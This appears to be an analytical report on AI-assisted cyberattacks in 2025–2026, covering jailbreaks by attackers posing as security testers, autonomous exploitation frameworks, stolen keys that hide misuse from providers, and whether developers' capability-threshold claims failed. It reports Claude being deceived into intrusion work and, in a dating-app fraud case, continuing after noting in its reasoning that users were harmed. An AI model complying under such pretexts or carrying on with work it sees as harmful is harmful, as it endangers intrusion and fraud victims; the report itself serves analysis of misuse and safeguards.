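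Of the 92 cases in which AI did attack work, the catalogue classes 25 as attacks the AI ran on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous. The other 197 cases include many frauds with cloned voices or faked video, which have little to do with breaking into computers, so the 45% figure would probably be higher if the catalogue covered only intrusions. Each entry also covers one operation, whatever its size, so a single faked phone call counts as much as the Cairn hacker's attempts on 1,200 shops.

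The catalogue counts published reports rather than attacks, and reports have multiplied for several reasons besides any growth in attacks. Since Anthropic's announcement in November 2025, investigators have known what to look for, and many of them work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. ARTEX and similar tools also leave recognisable traces. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and had already counted 126 in October when it reported on Vapor Panda. Much of that increase may be real, since ARTEX had only recently become available, but a company also finds more uses of a tool once it has learned to recognise it.

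Each observer misses different information. AI providers cannot see misuse of competitors' models or of open-weight models that attackers run privately, and security companies mostly see attacks on their customers. Censys, which scans the internet, found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles by early November, but some may belong to legitimate testers.

No one has measured what share of cyberattacks involves AI agents. To do so, investigators would need to examine a representative sample of intrusions, including the ordinary ones that nobody writes about. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, came closest to a general judgement in March 2026, when it wrote that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. That judgement was based on incidents that clients hired Mandiant to investigate, and it predates Cairn, ARTEX and exploit_agent.

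Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) puts the 2026 average at 11 a month, so August was unusually high even for that year. Google has not shown that AI caused the increase. One busy group or one widely used product with several flaws could produce such a month, and defenders may have detected more. exploit_agent does not help explain the rise, because it attacked flaws that the software makers had already fixed.

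There is better evidence that AI speeds up the use of known flaws. In late August, attackers exploited two linked flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. OKDIARIO reports that within a day researchers had used AI to write working exploits. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI launched exploits against hundreds of organisations.

### Speed and scale, or new methods?

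Google concluded that attackers in these intrusions still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but that AI let them work faster and attack more targets. Meyers likewise told reporters in South Korea that AI-powered hacking isn't necessarily a new form of attack and that companies with good monitoring can still detect it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

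Most documented cases fit this view. Phishing, stolen keys and webshells are much older than language models, and human attackers have long compared patches to find flaws. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 malicious actions they recorded to entries in the existing MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This is weaker support than it appears, because their method was to match actions to the catalogue. They also complained that the catalogue has no category for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next.

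Some attackers found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic described a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and the media. The activist used Claude to write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and created administrator accounts on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic also found a group in the Chinese city of Changsha whose AI agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. In a separate project, the group found flaws in a major security product and confirmed several of them in its own laboratory.

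In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought it might have prevented that.

These attackers found new flaws of familiar kinds. It is therefore reasonable to say that AI has brought speed and scale but no new methods, if "methods" means general techniques such as exploiting a web application. But attackers have also used AI on weaknesses that nobody had published.

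Scale can also change who becomes a victim. An attacker may well spend $50 on attacking a small shop's website or an old supplier portal that may not be worth a day of an expert's time. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems like these, which organisations protect less carefully than their main applications. Many of them have been fairly safe until now only because no competent attacker bothered with them.

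The current frameworks make attacks faster but also create a lot of suspicious traffic. Google described them as trading stealth for speed and expected later versions to be harder to detect. The suspicious traffic matters less if an attacker can finish in three hours and the victim's security team takes a day to respond.

It is less clear whether AI has removed the need for skill. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) presents Anthropic's report as evidence that lone criminals have caught up with state hackers, and the FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. But CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and considers it a sophisticated group. Two of the Changsha operators were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive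 hacking. The Cairn hacker's short instructions do not prove inexperience, since an expert could also write short instructions.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates provide the strongest evidence that attackers now need less knowledge, because they often relied on Claude to understand the systems they had entered. But they did know how to obtain credentials, sell data and extort companies. None of these cases includes a comparison with what the same people could have done without AI. The investigators can reasonably conclude that the attackers worked faster, but their claims about skill are mostly inferences.

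### Which models did the attackers use?

Attackers in the autumn of 2026 relied heavily on cheap Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the ARTEX installations that the FBI examined. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when an attacker presented the task as a legitimate security test. Vapor Panda also mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

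Users can connect Claude Code, Anthropic's program, to other companies' models, so its name in an incident report does not always mean that a Claude model did the work. Fagerland took the label "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash" on the Cairn hacker's component to mean that Claude Code was running a DeepSeek model. The South Korean bank attacker used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in ARTEX and ran other Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and xAI's Grok 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude itself to help find Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data.

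Many attackers also used models at someone else's expense. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Mandiant investigated similar thefts in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. A stolen key also hides the attacker, because the provider sees the activity under a legitimate customer's name. This is another reason providers' counts may be too low.

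In its September report, Anthropic said the cyber attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and credited their safeguards with greatly reducing the help they would give an attacker. The only misuse it reported of either model was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic said all of them failed.

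This finding covers the period up to August 2026, and by then attackers had had little opportunity to misuse these models. Only selected partners had access to Mythos models, and the public could use Fable 5 only from June, with an interruption. A criminal who chose Fable might also have received the answer from Opus 4.8, which handles Fable's cybersecurity requests. Anthropic did not explain how it would count such a case.

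None of the accounts of the October and November attacks names a Fable or Mythos model, so they don't contradict Anthropic's finding. They don't confirm it for the later period either, because CrowdStrike did not say which Claude model the South Korean banks' attacker consulted, and Google described exploit_agent's models only as several frontier and local ones.

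## Did the misuse contradict what developers had claimed?

OpenAI's definition of High is the most specific public standard from 2025 to compare the attacks with. But OpenAI wrote it for its own models, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude. The comparison can therefore suggest whether a rival's model of about the same age had an ability that OpenAI said its own models lacked, but it cannot prove that OpenAI was wrong about o3 or GPT-5. Anthropic thought the case probably reflected "consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", although it could see only how people used Claude.

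Under the definition, a model counts as High if, for example, it automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities.

### Did the espionage campaign reach High?

The confirmed victims may well have been "reasonably hardened", but nobody has shown that they were, and Anthropic did not describe their defences. They included large technology companies and government agencies, which probably spend a good deal on security. But large organisations have many possible entry points. Anthropic reported that Claude catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints on the targets' systems, and the attackers needed only one weak one. The group broke into at most about four of 30 targets, and those may have been the least protected.

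It is also doubtful that Claude automated whole operations, because people approved the exploits, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. Claude could have carried on without these approvals if the group simply wanted control over a sensitive operation, but perhaps not if the operators were catching its mistakes. Anthropic called Claude's fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which suggests that at least some of the checking was necessary. Someone could settle the question by rerunning the attack on a copy of a victim's network and approving every request automatically.

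OpenAI's framework does not mention stealth in its definition of High, but the company's December post described High partly in terms of "stealthy" intrusions. Anthropic's evidence about stealth concerns how long the group hid from Anthropic. The operators avoided notice for a while by posing as security testers, until Anthropic detected their sustained activity. Anthropic did not say whether the victims' security teams had noticed anything.

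The definition does not set a success rate either. A rate of about 13% would be poor for an attacker who needs to get into one particular network, but it might be enough for one who wants to try many networks cheaply. OpenAI's main worry about High was the volume of attacks.

The campaign comes closer to OpenAI's other example, automated discovery and exploitation. In the case Anthropic described in detail, Claude did everything from finding the flaw to testing the exploit, and an operator spent only a few minutes approving the exploit's use. The flaw was operationally relevant in any ordinary sense, because it led into a real network. Most people would also call the process automated, since a person only had to approve the last step.

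However, if one such success is enough, a much older model almost qualified. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* describes a 2024 experiment in which four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign put ten models into a simple agent framework and gave them public descriptions of 15 known flaws in open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13, and the other nine exploited none. GPT-4 did not have to discover the flaws, but it exploited them without human help. A year later, OpenAI redefined High and said that none of its models could yet pose severe risks. OpenAI presumably intended High to mean an ability broad and reliable enough to remove a bottleneck, rather than a few successes. Anthropic published one detailed example and no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude had that ability.

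The campaign better fits the wording of OpenAI's December post, which defines a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. Claude clearly gave meaningful assistance. But OpenAI published the post four weeks after Anthropic's report and returned to the framework's wording in February, so the post is poor evidence of what OpenAI had denied in April or August 2025.

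### Did the attacks of 2026 reach it?

The Cairn hacker's agents needed much less supervision. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that Snorre Fagerland, who discovered the operation, had assumed such agents would still need some. The hacker's agents broke into more than 100 of about 1,200 sites, or roughly 8%.

The targets are weaker evidence of High capability than the automation. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the agents tried familiar methods, such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and malicious file uploads. Two of the known targets were a standalone support site and a supplier's website, which companies often protect less well than their main systems. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application and got in through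 a related control panel instead. Whether that company was "reasonably hardened" depends on whether the term refers to its best-defended or its worst-defended system.

The agents also may not have completed whole operations. The hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, probably to steal money later, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. So the case is better evidence of automated exploitation than of fully automated operations.

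exploit_agent, the system that turned software fixes into attacks, matches OpenAI's wording on exploitation almost exactly. The definition does not require the flaws to be new, so n-days count. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, said an attacker had used language models to find vulnerabilities, write exploits and "gain unauthorised access to organisations". But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected or connect any particular exploit to the stolen data. The automation seems to have been complete up to the break-in, but its success rate is unknown.

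Systems like exploit_agent are also easy to notice. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* quotes Google as writing that they "currently trade stealth for velocity". This lack of stealth would count against a High rating under the December wording but not under the framework's.

Neither case contradicts an earlier denial. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was treating its newest models as High or Critical, and Anthropic had said that its models could help attackers. The Cairn hacker probably used a DeepSeek model, although TechRadar notes that this is hard to determine, and Google did not name the models behind exploit_agent. The cases suggest that an ability much like the one OpenAI had treated as High in February was available to criminals within about eight months, for a few dollars an attempt.

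The question of contradiction is therefore mainly about the 2025 campaign, which people can reasonably interpret in four ways.

### The case that inability failed

OpenAI could rate a model High if it removed a bottleneck to scaling attacks, even if it matched neither of OpenAI's examples. In espionage, one bottleneck is the supply of skilled people. Jacob Klein of Anthropic estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. Anthropic wrote that attackers could now use agents to do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers with the right set up". A month before Anthropic detected the campaign, OpenAI had rated GPT-5, a model of the same generation as the one the attackers used, below High.

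This argument depends on GPT-5 being able to do what Claude did. XBOW's August 2025 experiment offers some support, because GPT-5 did better in the company's hacking software than the combination of Claude and Gemini models it replaced. If Claude was good enough for the attackers, GPT-5 might well have been too. But XBOW tested attacks on individual applications, not intrusions that moved through a network, and nobody has independently checked its figures.

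The argument is more direct for Anthropic, because the attackers used its model. Anthropic's informal description of ASL-3 included letting elite attackers run many more operations at once, which is close to what the group did. But Anthropic had denied only that its models had catastrophically risky capabilities. The campaign does not show that this denial was false, because it does not show that Claude could have helped to cause a catastrophe.

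### The case that no claim was refuted

No developer had said that its model could not carry out most of an intrusion. OpenAI's claim in April 2025 was about severe risks, and the campaign did no reported damage on the scale OpenAI called severe. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for the campaign to cross. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach two defined levels, and the attackers did not use Gemini.

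This is the most accurate reading of the published wording, but the limited damage alone does not prove it. High and Critical describe what a model can do, so a model can reach either level before anyone uses it to cause severe harm. A group that used Claude to steal secrets from a few organisations might have been able to use it to disable a hospital. Defenders of OpenAI's rating need to argue that the ability itself fell short, and their best evidence is that people had to approve the main steps and check Claude's results.

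This attack didn't refute Anthropic's denial of catastrophic risk, but that is only weak evidence that the denial was true. Anthropic never said what test score or incident would show that a model was catastrophically risky, and hardly any attack short of a disaster could have refuted the denial.

### The case that the safeguards failed

The attackers had to deceive Claude because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work. The deception helped them only because Claude was able to do the work.

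Anthropic's response fits this reading. In its report, the company asked why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way. It answered that defenders need the same abilities and that Claude has strong safeguards, but did not claim that Claude lacked the ability to do serious harm. The changes it announced were also to safeguards. It improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

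The safeguards failed to different degrees. OpenAI's framework distinguishes the claim that users cannot get past a model's refusals from the claim that monitors will catch malicious users before they do unacceptable harm. Claude's refusals clearly failed. Anthropic's monitoring caught the group within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity, but only after the group had broken into several organisations.

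This is the best explanation of how the attack became possible, but it does not justify a claim that a model lacked the ability. Such a claim does not depend on safeguards, so a jailbreak does not excuse a developer that made one if the model turns out to have the ability. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had ever claimed that its safeguards made Claude safe from cyber misuse. It had given Opus 4 stronger protections for reasons other than the risk of hacking.

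### The case that the tests understated the models

Developers' tests may have missed what Claude could do in a better agent framework. Guru and colleagues report that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Separate programs let Claude run commands on other machines, control a browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked. Guru and colleagues concluded that this framework, not the range of techniques, set the group apart.

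OpenAI had tried to avoid underestimating its models. Its framework calls for tests with the best agent software available and treats the results as a lower bound on what people may achieve in practice. Other evidence suggests that the gap between test results and practice can be large. Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found no improvement, while OpenAI's own test showed a large one.

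None of this measures how much the attackers' software added. That would require running the same version of Claude on the same targets in both the attackers' framework and the testers'. Anthropic has the attackers' prompts and is in the best position to try, but its report does not describe such a test. Anthropic's testers had taken care with their own setup, using a specialised framework from Carnegie Mellon University for Opus 4's cyber ranges.

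The attackers also had the advantage of skilled people guiding the model. OpenAI's range tests mostly measured what a model could do alone, but o3 often completed the attack when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. A test of the model alone can therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence of what a professional could do with it. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues had included trials with human participants among the ways to test a model. Such trials would have come closer to what the attackers did.

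### What would the attackers have done without AI?

The espionage group relied mainly on standard open-source tools, and state hackers were breaking into companies and governments long before language models existed. Without Claude, the group would probably have attacked fewer organisations or used more people. Klein's figure of ten people is the only published estimate of the difference, and he did not explain how he reached it. Anthropic's report does not describe what the group did after Anthropic banned its accounts. If the group carried on at the same pace with its own staff, it could not have depended much on Claude.

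Whether that difference counts as uplift depends on the definition. Goemans and colleagues counted uplift only when an attacker performed at the level of a higher tier, so a professional state group that only saved labour might not qualify. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares what a novice can do using the model with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, but its cyber threshold has no such baseline. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it tracks only dangers that were not possible with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". By that standard, carrying out familiar attacks more cheaply or in greater numbers could be enough.

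The University of Illinois experiment gave every model the same framework and tools. GPT-4 succeeded and nine other models failed completely, so the tools alone do not explain the result. The experiment did not compare GPT-4 with people, but Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that GPT-4 did nothing an expert human could not do.

Investigators of later attacks reached similar conclusions. CyberInsider describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which agents scanned for vulnerabilities, collected credentials and fixed their own errors. Google's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence mattered, not their techniques. Experts can also compare software before and after a fix, as exploit_agent did, but Hindustan Times notes that the work is slow and labour-intensive. When AI does it faster, organisations have less time to install the fix.

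In the Cairn case, agents carried out a hundred successful intrusions in about three weeks. At about 23 hours each, these would have taken one person roughly 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This probably overstates the labour saved, because an expert might have needed far less than 23 hours per site, and the automatic scanners criminals already had for common flaws such as SQL injection might have found a way into some of the same sites.

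There is less evidence on whether AI lowers the skill attackers need. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fox Business that advances in AI let "increasingly less sophisticated adversaries" run complex espionage campaigns (*Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). The 2025 campaign is a poor example of this, since Anthropic considered the group behind it well resourced and professional.

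Guru and colleagues offer better but indirect evidence. Among the 832 banned accounts, the correlation between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Less skilled people were therefore often using Claude for dangerous work. But the score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded, and Anthropic could not observe what the same people would have managed without Claude. Researchers could measure that by giving comparable groups the same targets and letting only some groups use a model.

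### Did the misuse change the developers' conclusions?

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it on 13 November. OpenAI first treated a model as High twelve weeks later, on 5 February 2026, but gave reasons other than the misuse for the rating.

OpenAI based its December warning on test scores and did not mention the campaign. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that OpenAI was concerned about models working alone for longer, which could make brute-force attacks (trying many possibilities) more practical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it was the first model to pass all three of the company's tests. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI cited internal tests and expert assessments in August when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

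The campaign may still have influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's framework states that past deployment experience helps the company understand existing risks, and a company need not publish every reason for a decision. But the High rating, which came five months after the campaign was detected, applied to a new model, and OpenAI did not revise its earlier conclusion about GPT-5. The five-month gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI was slow to correct a mistake.

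Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro also came from tests, and Google published it before Anthropic disclosed the campaign.

Anthropic responded to the misuse more openly, but mainly by changing its safeguards. It improved its detection after the campaign, and Guru and colleagues wrote that their study of banned accounts had led to further changes. Anthropic based its conclusions about capability on tests. Goemans and colleagues had wanted developers to revise a safety case when monitoring uncovered new risks. Anthropic discussed the campaign in the system card for Opus 4.5, less than two weeks after reporting it, but kept its conclusion from May almost word for word. It stopped denying catastrophic cyber capabilities in February 2026, after Opus 4.6 saturated its tests and showed unexpected abilities in informal trials.

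## Is cyber the first domain where an inability claim failed in real use?

The answer is yes only if a developer relied on a claim of inability in cyber and people then misused a model in a way that showed the ability the developer had denied.

OpenAI relied on an inability claim about cyber in April 2025, although only for severe harm, and Anthropic made a vaguer one. Attackers misused Claude later that year. But the published evidence does not establish that the espionage campaign showed an ability either company had denied, so cyber is a disputed case. It could still be the first if biology, persuasion and fraud offer no stronger, earlier case.

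### Biology

Developers also relied on inability claims in biology. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its best models could not yet pose severe risks, naming both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 protections.

Neither company kept the claim for long. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model had reached the capability threshold for these protections, but its policy requires them unless it has determined that a model is far enough below that threshold.

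OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, published on 17 July 2025, explains that the company treated the launch as High for biology and chemistry although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, while the system card placed GPT-5 below High for cyber. OpenAI therefore gave up its claim of inability in biology more than six months before it treated a model as High for cyber. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting before it had definitive evidence.

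A trial that summer suggests the claim may still have been true when the companies gave it up. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

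Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and there were signs of one. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no large effect.

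Test scores had suggested otherwise. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that incorrect advice was common, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

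So the tests of biological knowledge seem to have overstated how much the models could help a beginner, while cyber tests may have understated what attackers could do with Claude in a good agent framework. But the trial covered only novices using mid-2025 models, so it does not show how much a trained scientist would gain or what newer models can do.

The best argument that a biological claim failed comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 and summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's biological risk rating in the autumn of 2025. Since that summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said high-school biology students could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded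 AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes the answers as workable.

If the lower rating meant that OpenAI again considered GPT-5 unable to help a novice, the company was relying on a claim of inability in biology while people were misusing the model. That would make biology about as early a case as cyber. But a guide that looks easy to follow may not work. Participants in the trial also got step-by-step instructions from models, and they completed the full sequence no more often than the others. Nobody has confirmed that a ChatGPT user turned one of these answers into a weapon.

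In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, and said that to its knowledge no company had published such evidence before. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) presented the cases as possible weapons development, but Anthropic did not say the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. This agrees with its earlier tests, in which even stronger models from 2025 were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. But Anthropic was assessing its own earlier conclusion,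 using conversations that outsiders cannot read.

In another case, Claude Opus 5 gave more help. In about an hour, it drafted an entire grant application for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and the draft included the central hypothesis and experimental design. But by then Anthropic no longer ruled out that its newest models could help a sophisticated user, so the case did not contradict a claim of inability.

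### Persuasion and influence operations

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. When OpenAI replaced this version in April 2025, it wrote that its models' limitations had "until now" made it confident they were safe in the areas the framework tracked. Because persuasion had been one of those areas until that day, the statement can be read as a claim of inability about persuasion, although OpenAI's examples were biology and cybersecurity.

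Developers had observed people using their models for influence operations since 2024, more than a year before the espionage campaign. These operations do not establish persuasion as the first domain where an inability claim failed, because they do not show that the models could cause severe harm through persuasion, which is the ability OpenAI would have been denying.

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations, and most of the material Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers seem to have responded. The operations that reached the most real people did so through state media. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for a radio station that the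 Wagner Group had reportedly funded. The station already had listeners, so its reach doesn't show that Claude's material was persuasive.

The users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) made modest requests. Some asked for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity costs. Such cases show that models can produce propaganda quickly and in many languages, an ability developers had not denied. They do not show whether a model can change many people's minds.

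OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on the grounds that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, not because of new evidence about what models could do. It said it would handle these risks through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators.

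In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's reasoning, arguing that the company was considering only ordinary, reversible harms and that the threat would not stay ordinary. His objection is about future models, so the weak results of past operations do not refute it. Because of OpenAI's decision, its framework has contained no persuasion rating since April 2025 that later misuse could prove wrong.

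### Fraud

Criminals were using AI for fraud well before the cyber cases. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists a May 2023 fraud in the Chinese city of Baotou, in which the criminal used face-swapping software on a video call. It also lists a January 2024 case involving the engineering company Arup, in which criminals used a deepfake video call in Hong Kong, and grades the use of AI in that case as confirmed.

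An earlier harm, such as deepfake fraud, counts as an earlier failure only if somebody had claimed that it could not happen. Neither version of OpenAI's framework had a category for fraud, and Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that the misuse its policy addressed was mainly attacks with the most dangerous kinds of weapons. A company that sells voice or video tools may have made such a claim, but the main developers' safety policies do not contain one. Criminals also often make deepfakes with specialised software, which the system cards for chat models do not cover.

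Chat models have since become useful to fraudsters as well. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts belonging to romance scammers. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to continue the conversations. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not do. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a user was being harmed and continued anyway. This was a failure of safeguards rather than of an inability claim, since nobody had suggested that Claude could not hold a flirtatious conversation.

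Conventional weapons are a similar case. Anthropic caught a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic called this a new category of misuse and had published no threshold for it.

### Why cyber might come first

If cyber is the first domain, the most likely reason is that an attacker can do almost everything on a computer, so a model with the right tools can carry out much of an attack itself. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, people had to handle the pipettes and keep the cells alive, so even good advice could help only those able to follow it.

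Failed attacks are also cheap. The Cairn hacker could afford to fail at more than nine sites in ten because each attempt cost about $5. Participants in the trial could repeat a task as often as they liked, but many procedures took days, so a mistake used up much of the eight weeks.

An attacker can usually tell quickly whether an exploit works by seeing whether the server runs the command, and a model can use that result to correct itself. Someone running an influence operation may never find out whether an article changed any votes. Quick checking probably also helps developers improve their models, since they can automatically reward a model when its code works. They do this mainly to sell better programming tools, but the same skill is useful for attacks.

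Far more people also have a motive to carry out cyberattacks than to make a biological weapon, which very few people want to do. Criminals were making money from computer break-ins before language models existed and could use a new tool at once.

These reasons help explain why serious misuse appeared early in cyber, but not why developers were still claiming inability when it did. They had already withdrawn the claim in biology, probably because a mistake there could kill so many people. If OpenAI had been as cautious about cyber in July 2025 as it was about biology, the espionage campaign would have raised questions only about safeguards. Cyber's place in the order therefore depends partly on how long developers kept claiming inability.

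### Would anyone have noticed an earlier failure?

Another explanation is that cyber misuse is the easiest to see. When Claude runs the commands in an attack, Anthropic has a record of the attack itself. In an influence operation, Anthropic sees people planning and writing the material but not what happens to it after publication.

Biological misuse is much harder to recognise than cyber misuse. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a careful user will mention only the vaccine. The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a platform for virologists sent requests through a service that kept no record of their content. The research concerned chikungunya, which spreads naturally,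 so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

A model might therefore have helped with dangerous biological work in 2024 or 2025, disproving its developer's claim of inability, without the developer knowing. There is no evidence that this happened, but the absence of reports is only weak evidence that it did not, because companies had published no reports of this kind before September 2026.

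The objection matters less for fraud and influence operations. Fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone, even if they never learn that AI was involved. Outsiders can also see influence operations once they are public. Anthropic found the Central African one after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group. More importantly, better records of fraud would not reveal a failed claim of inability if no developer had made one. Better visibility could change the order only if it revealed a hidden case in biology, or an influence operation that had far more effect than anyone realised.

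### What does the case teach?

Anthropic wrote in September that it had stopped the misuse in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI pointed out that it had written the first version of its framework well before models reached their current abilities, and that the framework had already guided its preparations for High capability in biology. On this favourable view, the espionage campaign exposed a weakness while the damage was still limited, and the developers had a process for responding.

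Some evidence suggests that safeguards work. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills by collecting its answers to train their own model. They gave up because of Fable's safeguards, but then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected. Bans have limits too, since the operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of losing its accounts.

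It is also hard to know whether the harm from the espionage campaign was tolerable, because Anthropic did not name the victims or say in detail what the attackers stole. A government that lost secrets may judge the harm differently from the company whose model the attackers used. The damage was limited partly because the attackers wanted information, not disruption.

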